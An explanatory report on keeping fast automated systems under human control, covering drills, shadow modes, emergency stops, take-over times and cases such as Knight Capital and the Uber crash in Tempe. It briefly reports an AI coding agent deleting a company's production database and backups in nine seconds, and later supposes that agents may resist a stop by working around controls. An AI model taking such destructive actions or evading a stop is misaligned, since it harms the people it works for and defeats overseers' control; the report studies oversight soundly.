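# Human oversight of high-speed automated systems: drills, shadow modes and emergency stops

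## What drills, shadow modes and emergency stops are, and what testing them means

Some automated systems can do serious harm before a person can normally notice a fault, decide what to do and act. These include trading programs, driverless cars, flight controls and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by taking actions such as running code or using accounts. People try to stay in charge of such systems in three main ways: they practise taking over (drills), compare the machine's decisions with human ones (shadow modes and parallel review), and build in a way to halt the machine (emergency stops).

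On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost control of a trading system. It had put new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its share orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed the eighth, which still held a disused function. When the market opened, that server began sending orders without counting the ones already filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

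The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recounts in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) that Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw positions building up, but their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for halting the order router, so orders kept flowing while its engineers looked for the bug. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the fault to those servers.

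### The three mechanisms

A *drill* is a planned exercise in which people practise detecting a fault, taking over or shutting down, and someone records the result. It is meant to keep people able to do a job they almost never have to do. A drill with a runaway router would have shown Knight's engineers that they had no rule for when to disconnect it. Drills also carry risks. After a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011, one Knight trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million.

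In *shadow mode*, a system runs on live inputs but its outputs have no effect, so its operators can compare them with what people, or an older system, actually did. In *parallel review*, people separately judge a share of a live system's decisions, and someone then compares the two sets of judgements. Testers can also check the reviewers with *seeded errors*, which are known faults placed among the real cases to see who finds them. These methods check whether decisions are good, but none of them halts the system. They can also miss faults in parts of the system they don't cover. At Knight, the seven updated servers processed their orders correctly, so a shadow run would have exposed the fault only if it had included the eighth.

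An *emergency stop* is a control that halts a system or brings it to a safe state. In AI policy it is usually called a "kill switch". Switching a system off is not always safe, for example when it is driving a car in the fast lane of a motorway. A stop also limits harm without undoing it. When Knight's orders ceased, the firm still held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short.

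How much drills, shadow modes and emergency stops can do depends on the person's role. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguished a human *in the loop*, who approves a system's output, from a human *on the loop*, who monitors the system and can intervene. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before acting, whereas a human on the loop has to respond to what it has already done. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second that morning, too many for a person to approve each one.

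### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the start of a fault and serious harm. Three things have to fit inside it:

detection time + decision time + action time ≤ time budget

Suppose a fault costs $10 million a minute, about Knight's average, and people need 4 minutes to notice it, 5 to decide what to do and 1 to act. The loss is 10 × (4 + 5 + 1) = $100 million. An automatic limit that stops the system after 2 seconds reduces the loss to 10 × 2/60, or about $0.33 million, 300 times less.

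In the same calculation, only a tenth of the loss occurs during the minute of action, so replacing a one-minute shutdown with an instant one saves $10 million. An alarm that cuts detection from 4 minutes to 1 saves $30 million. Agreeing in advance that the operator will stop the system first and investigate afterwards could save most of the $50 million lost while deciding. These estimates assume that losses mount at a steady rate and that the first intervention works, which it did not at Knight.

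The Knight account that collected the runaway positions had a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to a control that would automatically block further orders. At that morning's average pace, the positions would have passed $2 million in about one second.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adds up times in a similar way when it judges whether plant staff can carry out manual actions during a fire. Its *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) starts timing when a cue reaches the operator, then counts diagnosis time and implementation time. Implementation includes fetching tools, travelling to the equipment, operating it and checking that the action worked. An estimate of "one minute to act" that covers only pressing a button probably leaves out most of this.

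The NRC also wants crews to have time to spare, because a real fire slows people in ways an exercise cannot copy. An expert panel arrived at a margin of 100%, which would give a crew twice as long as it took in the demonstration, though the NRC offers this as an illustration, not a fixed rule. Process engineers commonly use a similar rule of thumb for automatic trips, which should take less than half the time it takes the fault to become dangerous. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) describes this rule as apparently a judgement about how cautious to be.

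Some faults happen too fast for anyone to react. In April 2026 an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The agent did it with a single call to the cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A person on the loop had essentially no chance to stop the deletion, but a person in the loop could have refused the call before it ran. Blocking the agent's permission to delete backups would not have required anyone's attention during the event.

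Sometimes, though, people have more time to intervene than it seems. Knight's warning e-mails began at about 8:01 and the market opened at 9:30, so anyone who read and understood them would have had almost an hour and a half to act.

### When oversight works

Time is only one condition for effective oversight. In 2025 a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, brought together computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers to work out what makes human oversight of AI effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting framework, in which oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Where the job is to catch errors, success depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

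The framework breaks these conditions into smaller checks, and Knight failed nearly all of them. Overseers need the right information, but the monitoring screen did not show the limits. They have to notice it, but staff did not generally read that type of e-mail. They have to interpret it correctly, but the account mixed positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones came from. They need the skill and authority to intervene, but the engineers had no guidance on when to disconnect. Finally, the intervention has to address the problem, but the engineers' intervention made it worse.

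*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), on which the framework builds, argues that overseers need power over the system, knowledge of the situation and fitting intentions. The last condition is easier to overlook. A supervisor whose bonus depends on throughput may see the fault, have the switch within reach and still wait.

Oversight works only when all its conditions hold together. If each of the three main conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, oversight would succeed only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A firm that checks its alarm, its staff and its stop button on separate days can therefore pass every check and still have a 27% chance of failing when it needs all three in sequence.

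### Tested and theoretical oversight

Oversight is tested when it has a measured record under realistic conditions, and theoretical when it rests only on a design, a rule or a job description. An organisation that has tested its oversight can say who took the test, which fault they faced, how much warning they had, how often they succeeded and how long they took. The claim "Two trained operators watch the system at all times" includes none of these details. A result that includes them all would be "Nine of ten crews, picked at random and without notice, halted a runaway order router within three minutes", and a reader could then argue about whether three minutes is good enough.

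Knight had plenty of oversight on paper. The SEC found that the firm's compliance review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and did not cover what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the written procedures told them to evaluate the controls or only to note that they existed. In March 2012, five months before the collapse, the chief executive signed a certification that the firm had "processes" to comply with the market access rule.

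Regulators of AI now face the same choice. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. An auditor can work through a checklist of items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has been trained. Or researchers can put overseers in front of the system for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. The second approach produces actual evidence of how overseers perform, but it takes money and expertise, its results may not carry over to another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat it. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the two. The expense is a much stronger objection for a small firm that screens job applicants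 than for the operator of a system that can lose $10 million a minute.

Asking overseers how well they are doing is no substitute for testing them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. These were brief laboratory tasks with mostly intermediate programmers, so the success rate is weak evidence of how professional teams perform. The gap between confidence and performance is the more useful finding, because a firm that relied on its reviewers' own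 reports would not have seen it.

Measurements from real workplaces are scarce. According to a literature review in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on AI oversight is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of rather artificial checking tasks.

### What a clean record proves

A crew that has passed all *n* of its drills could still have a failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. If its true chance of failing each drill is *p* and the drills are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit on *p*, which is close to 3/*n* for small *p* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended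 it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. They gave it for *n* above 30, since it slightly overestimates the limit in smaller samples.

| Faultless trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | about 14% (the 3/*n* rule gives 15%) |
| 29 | just under 10% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A crew that fails one time in seven could still pass twenty drills in a row, which would take five years at one per quarter. If the crew failed one of the twenty, the upper bound on its failure rate would rise to about 22%.

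These numbers matter in industries that already put a figure on human response. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats an alarm at a hazardous plant and the operator who must answer it as a single safety function. According to the HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a function claimed to have a failure chance below one in ten falls under a stricter standard. Showing a failure chance that low with 95% confidence takes 29 drills without a failure, so 20 are not enough.

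A single demonstration shows very little about how often an action will succeed. The NRC therefore distinguishes *feasible* actions from *reliable* ones. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of the real event. Twenty runs of one scenario with one crew are not twenty independent trials, because by the third run the crew knows what is coming. More drills can reduce the statistical uncertainty, but they don't correct for important differences between the drills and a real emergency, such as the drills being easier.

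The NRC's instructions show how much work it takes to make a drill resemble a real emergency. The plant should choose the crew at random, and not from those who trained most recently. Tools should be where they are normally kept, and if a valve wheel tends to stick, nobody should loosen it beforehand. People who would have to come from the far side of the site in an emergency should start there in the drill. Even a drill that follows these instructions largely lacks the smoke, noise and fear of a real emergency.

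The choice of fault matters just as much. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. A tester who used only one task could have honestly reported either figure. Warning also had an effect, as participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task had come in between. The second group is too small for the exact rates to mean much, but the difference is a reason to distrust drills that begin with an announcement, since a real fault usually comes after a long stretch in which everything worked.

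*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build AI agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so no one can list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance. Testers therefore have no full list of faults from which to draw a fair sample. They can still seed faults of known kinds and count how many the overseers catch, but the bound of 3/*n* then holds only for those kinds.

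## Four views on how to keep fast automation under human control

Engineers, psychologists and lawyers have argued for over forty years about what to do when a machine acts faster than the person in charge of it. Some want to keep that person in practice, and some want automatic limits. Others think it is a mistake to rely on an overseer at all, and a fourth group trusts a safeguard only after someone has tested it. Several of the writers below hold more than one of these views.

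### Keep people practised

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic case for practice. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works and power stations. She observed that designers automated these plants because they thought operators unreliable, yet left operators the tasks the designers could not automate. Those tasks were mostly watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

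Taking over is hard partly because manual skill fades. An experienced operator moves a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and corrects until the output swings back and forth. An expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may be no better than a beginner. He also takes over when something has already gone wrong, so he can't easily tell whether a bad reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

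Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned their skills running plants by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has just been summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

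Watching the machine does not keep anyone ready, because experiments on vigilance found that after about half an hour even motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the machine, and someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

Bainbridge proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, where that was impossible, training them on simulators. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work.

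The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, fits her argument well. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts how ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, and more than a minute into the emergency the aircraft was still above 30,000 feet, high enough to recover. It hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, so the crew did not fail for lack of time to react. Both junior pilots had done most of their flying in Airbus aircraft, in which pilots monitor more than they steer.

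The stall warning was a problem too, along with the lack of practice. When the nose rose far enough, the computer rejected its readings and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the warning started again. Either better training or a better warning might have saved the aircraft.

Later writers have applied Bainbridge's argument to AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that lawmakers can give a person the power to overrule a machine but cannot keep that person skilled enough to know when to use that power. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, would treat a company as negligent if it did not teach its operators how its AI fails. Htin bases this proposal on an American railway rule that requires staff to learn the limits of automatic train control.

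Flight 447 gives people who favour practice a good answer to those who would rather install automatic limits. In normal flight, the aircraft's computers overrode any command that would stall it, but they needed airspeed readings to do so. When the sensors froze, the crew lost that protection.

### Let machines stop machines

Bainbridge also argued strongly for automatic limits. She wrote that the machine should shut the process down if doing so is simple and cheap. An operator can do it if the process can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

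Between those extremes, operators can gain time by rehearsing their responses until they can carry them out without thinking. If an emergency requires more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine should perform some of them.

Process-safety and market engineers both start from how quickly a fault becomes dangerous. By the rule of thumb that Dearden described, a fault that becomes dangerous in ten seconds needs a trip that finishes in under five, and no operator can act that fast. Knight Capital's $2 million limit would have been such a trip if anyone had connected it to a block on orders. People still set the threshold beforehand and decide afterwards whether it is safe to restart, since neither job requires them to act faster than the fault.

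The best evidence for this position comes from accidents in which people disabled a working safeguard. In March 1979 the reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut down automatically, as designed, after a water supply was blocked. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators, who had no direct reading of the water level, concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Elish quotes a journalist who said that "the plant would have saved itself" without the operators.

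In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, but Uber's software disabled that feature whenever it was driving. According to press coverage that Elish cites, the Volvo's system would probably have stopped the car in time.

These cases are also a reply to Bainbridge's followers. Practice cannot shorten a human response to a fraction of a second, and a trained crew that misunderstands what is happening can defeat a safeguard that is working correctly. Google's self-driving car team concluded that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a driver in the hardest moments, and changed its plans.

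Three Mile Island is an awkward example for the engineers, however, because it shows that automatic limits still depend on the people who maintain them. The automatic protection had partly failed before anyone in the control room touched it. Two days earlier, maintenance staff had tested some valves on the backup water supply and left them closed, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

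It also depends on someone choosing the right quantity to measure. Bainbridge warned that a good controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Engineers can easily write a limit on dollars or pressure, and they can forbid an AI agent to delete backups, but they would struggle to write a threshold for "doing something the customer would not want".

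### Do not rely on the overseer

Critics of human oversight think both camps have been too generous to the institutions that buy and build these systems. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared each demand with research on how people use algorithms.

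An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Giving reviewers real discretion does not reliably help either. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court, but often to detain people whose scores favoured release. "Meaningful" review is supposed to require that reviewers understand the algorithm, yet in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong answers more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

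Green's second objection is that oversight makes bad systems acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence under review because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score if it changes nothing, and that if it does change sentences, the court should have examined how good it was.

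Most of Green's evidence concerns judges, police officers and caseworkers, who have far more time than a trader or a test driver. This strengthens his argument, because they failed even without time pressure. But it limits the argument too, because a runaway order router is much easier to recognise as faulty than a biased risk score. Green also cites a more encouraging evaluation, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors.

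Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, is more concerned with who gets the blame. She uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the way the nearest human absorbs the blame for a crash and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Early headlines about Three Mile Island blamed human error, although the control room had misled its operators. Within days of the Uber crash, the local police chief said the company was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver, who had reportedly been streaming a television show, while Uber settled with the victim's family.

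Elish does not oppose automation, which she credits with making flying much safer. She also describes how the press blamed the computer instead of the operators when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The operators had no way to see the fault, and investigators had spent months on it before the story broke. Her examples show how operators can be blamed, but a few famous accidents are not enough to establish how often this happens.

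Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?* that late intervention is too slow and inconsistent, so the important decisions should come before launch. For example, police officers might pick out a suspicious van by its route, timing and location. If those cues are regular enough to guide an officer, Santoro would put them in the model, which can apply them consistently. He still wants managers to watch the results.

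His examples are hypothetical, and his method works only for cues and failures that someone can describe in advance. It is also unclear whether an officer's sense of what looks suspicious should be copied at scale.

These critics have also turned to AI agents, which act faster than the systems they criticized before. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that a human in the loop is not enough for agents, because they act quickly across many systems and a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow.

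Regulators have taken up much of this criticism. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, questioned twelve common assumptions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The table pairs each assumption with a case the EDPS used against it.

| Assumption | Case against it |
|---|---|
| The system will stay within the conditions it was built for | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
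| It will hand over when a case is unusual | A British symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not sway human judgement | 27 radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham, England, often followed a reoffending score |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Outside advisers on the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change its use |
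| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the nose down |
| Operators have the means to override | Some managers at Polish job centres discouraged or forbade overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | In a test with 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong advice led to worse choices |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
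| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in reading a domestic-violence score |
| Operators are able to do it | The Uber safety driver was watching a show |
| Operators have the right intentions | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, had targets that rewarded volume |

One counterexample is enough to show that an assumption can fail, but the EDPS does not estimate how often each assumption fails. It still supports human oversight, and recommends more time for review, protection for staff who override the system, and training that exposes them to the system's failures.

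Green doubts that such improvements can go far enough. He points out that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Even if reviewers corrected every wrong prediction, an unjust system would still be unjust.

### Count only what has been tested

Testers judge operators, limits and design rules by how well each has performed in a realistic trial. Langer and colleagues worry that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant with the EU's AI Act, because an organisation can always explain afterwards why its version of oversight was the best available.

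Green reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. He would presume that human oversight does not work "unless proven otherwise" and require the agency to prove that it does. Developers would first study how ordinary people use the algorithm in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then repeat the study with the professionals who will use it. The agency would keep monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the system, however good the results.

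Measuring the wrong quantity can mislead. The EDPS mentions an audit that found police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Suppose such a system is right 95% of the time. A perfect reviewer would agree with it in 95% of cases and catch every error. A reviewer who objected to one case in twenty at random would also agree in 95% of cases, but would catch only 5% of the errors. Testing both reviewers with seeded errors could reveal the difference.

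A tester can reply to Green's pessimism that average performance is a poor guide to how a particular crew will do. Most overseers may do badly, but one with good information, a clear fault to look for and a stop within reach may do well, and a trial would reveal this. Automatic limits need trials too. The closed valves at Three Mile Island were part of a safeguard that was in the plant's design but did not work during the accident.

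The hardest objection to this camp is that people don't always agree on which decisions are failures. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions which no system can satisfy at once, so nobody can just count how often an overseer catches an unfair decision. This is a serious problem for testing oversight in welfare and sentencing, but much less of one for runaway trades or a car heading for a pedestrian, so fast physical and financial systems are the best place to insist on testing.

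### Where the four views part

Everyone from Bainbridge onwards accepts that some faults happen too fast for people to handle, but they disagree about how many. If drivers and pilots can take over competently within a few seconds, practice can prepare them for a wide range of emergencies. If they need much longer, automatic limits have to handle most emergencies.

How useful drills are depends on whether operators retain the skills until a real event and can apply them to a fault nobody rehearsed. Bainbridge assumed that general strategies would carry over to such faults. Green's evidence that automation bias persists after training gives some reason to doubt this, though it comes from people judging a machine's advice rather than taking the controls.

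Parallel running appeals most to testers, because it produces a record on real cases. The EDPS is warier of reviewing a sample of live decisions. Reviewers see those decisions after they have taken effect and may never find an error outside the sample. A parallel run avoids the harm from live errors, but a good result may not predict what happens once people start reacting to the system.

Engineers who trust automatic limits also have to show that their stops work when needed and don't trip so often that staff bypass them. The consequences of stopping matter too. Bainbridge distinguished plants that can simply shut down from aircraft in flight, which someone or something has to stabilise.

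Some AI systems may act against a stop, for example by working around a control that blocks their task. Bainbridge, Green and Elish wrote about machines that break down or judge badly, rather than ones that resist being stopped. If an agent does resist, a well-drilled operator could press the button in time and still fail to stop it. A test on an agent that happened to cooperate would then overstate how safe the stop was.

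The camps also disagree about what the law should require. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to interrupt a high-risk system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves the system in a safe state. Bainbridge's followers would also make practice compulsory, and Green would require evidence and public approval before an agency could use the system.

Htin works from a formula that American courts use for negligence. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

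*B* < *P* × *L*

If Knight had faced a 1% chance of losing $460 million, the expected loss would have been $4.6 million, and leaving out an automatic block that cost $1 million would have been negligent. The formula breaks down when a hospital asks a doctor to check an AI that detects patterns no human can see. No amount of effort would be enough, so *B* is effectively infinite and nobody is negligent under the formula.

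Htin would therefore presume the developer negligent after an unexplained harm, unless the developer could show it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Testers have reason to be uneasy about that exception, because a developer could qualify for it largely by producing documents. A Californian proposal for verified kill switches is closer to what testers want.

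## Can a person step in quickly enough?

The number of emergencies a person can handle depends first on how long they need to take over. Driving researchers have measured this time more often than anyone else, usually in simulators where the car drives itself until the driver has to take control.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over from an automated car, with 4,556 participants in total. Take-over time ran from the warning, or from the dangerous event if the car gave no warning, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 85 metres.

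Drivers' average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across experimental conditions, partly because the tasks differed. People took 0.87 seconds in one experiment where they only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared. They took almost 20 seconds in another, where the car counted down for 60 seconds before handing over. Drivers who have extra time tend to use it, for instance to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. In the most urgent situations, such as a collision at most eight seconds away, the average was 2.25 seconds.

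Some studies changed one condition and kept the others the same, which gives a better idea of what slows people down.

| Change | Effect on average take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby (few studies) | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a screen or text without holding it | +0.29 s |
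| Being able to anticipate the request (few studies) | −0.54 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |
| Audible warning instead of a purely visual one (few studies) | −1.41 s |

Drivers take over faster on a second attempt, so the overall average may be too optimistic. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded times come from drivers who had already taken over at least once. Someone whose car has worked perfectly for months would probably be slower.

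Crashes also depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average one. Suppose take-over times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 15% of drivers would then need more than 4 seconds, 2% more than 7 seconds and 0.3% more than 10. Real drivers may do worse, because the averages leave out people who never reacted.

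A driver can also have both hands on the wheel without understanding the situation. Many studies counted a take-over once the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Some found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that concluded less than seven seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, and another that found ten seconds adequate. Taking over well therefore seems to take roughly three times as long as starting to steer.

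Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. People may respond less urgently in a simulator because nobody can get hurt, so Zhang and colleagues trust the direction of these effects more than the exact times. They recommend giving drivers more time, by building sensors with a longer range, over trying to make drivers respond faster.

### Why people stop watching

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited comes from the work of the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. In the 1940s he asked people to watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Later researchers found a related problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine poorly because it seldom fails.

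The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed this research after the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), cites evidence of complacency among air traffic controllers, flight crews and the crew of a passenger ship that ran aground. People are also worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, so human supervision can get worse as a machine becomes more reliable.

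Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours and its supervisor misses 20% of the failures. One failure gets past the supervisor every 5,000 hours. If engineers make the system ten times more reliable but the supervisor now misses 80% of failures, one gets through every 12,500 hours. The system and supervisor together are then only 2.5 times safer.

People who stay out of a task also lose track of what is going on, even if they are looking at the screen. In 1995 the researchers Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on it fully took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because they had been receiving information passively instead of working with it.

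### Two to four seconds in Tempe

The operator of the Uber test car had completed the same route 73 times with the automation on. On the night of the crash in March 2018, she spent 34% of her driving time looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down for the last time six seconds before impact and looked back up one second before it.

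The car's radar detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software did not use her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

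Even then the car did not brake. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make it brake violently, so they had programmed it to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when that second began. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That seems fair, but urgent take-overs in the simulator studies took 2.25 seconds on average, near the bottom of that range, so some attentive operators would have been too late.

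An alert might have made a large difference. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had warned the same operator that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later.

The Volvo's own safety system, which Uber had disabled, would have needed even less time. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and in all of them the automatic brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the predicted impact. The car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got broadly similar results with a real car and a moving dummy. Uber had switched the system off because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. After the crash, Uber changed its radar's frequencies and left the Volvo system on.

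The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but also described her distraction as typical of automation complacency. Uber could have expected this problem and had few ways to detect it. Five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely watched the video from the camera facing the operator. Uber later restored the second operator and installed a camera system that alerts drivers who look away for several seconds.

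### One minute at a Patriot battery

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. An American general later asked army researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, took up the question. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that the system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator approves, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

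The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed they were under attack. They had about a minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, killing both airmen. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

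A minute was enough time for the Patriot crew to hold fire, but they had little to check the computer's answer against. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a partial view of the airspace. The device that identified the Tornado as friendly had almost certainly failed without the Tornado's crew knowing. The Patriot crew had trained to act fast and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms.

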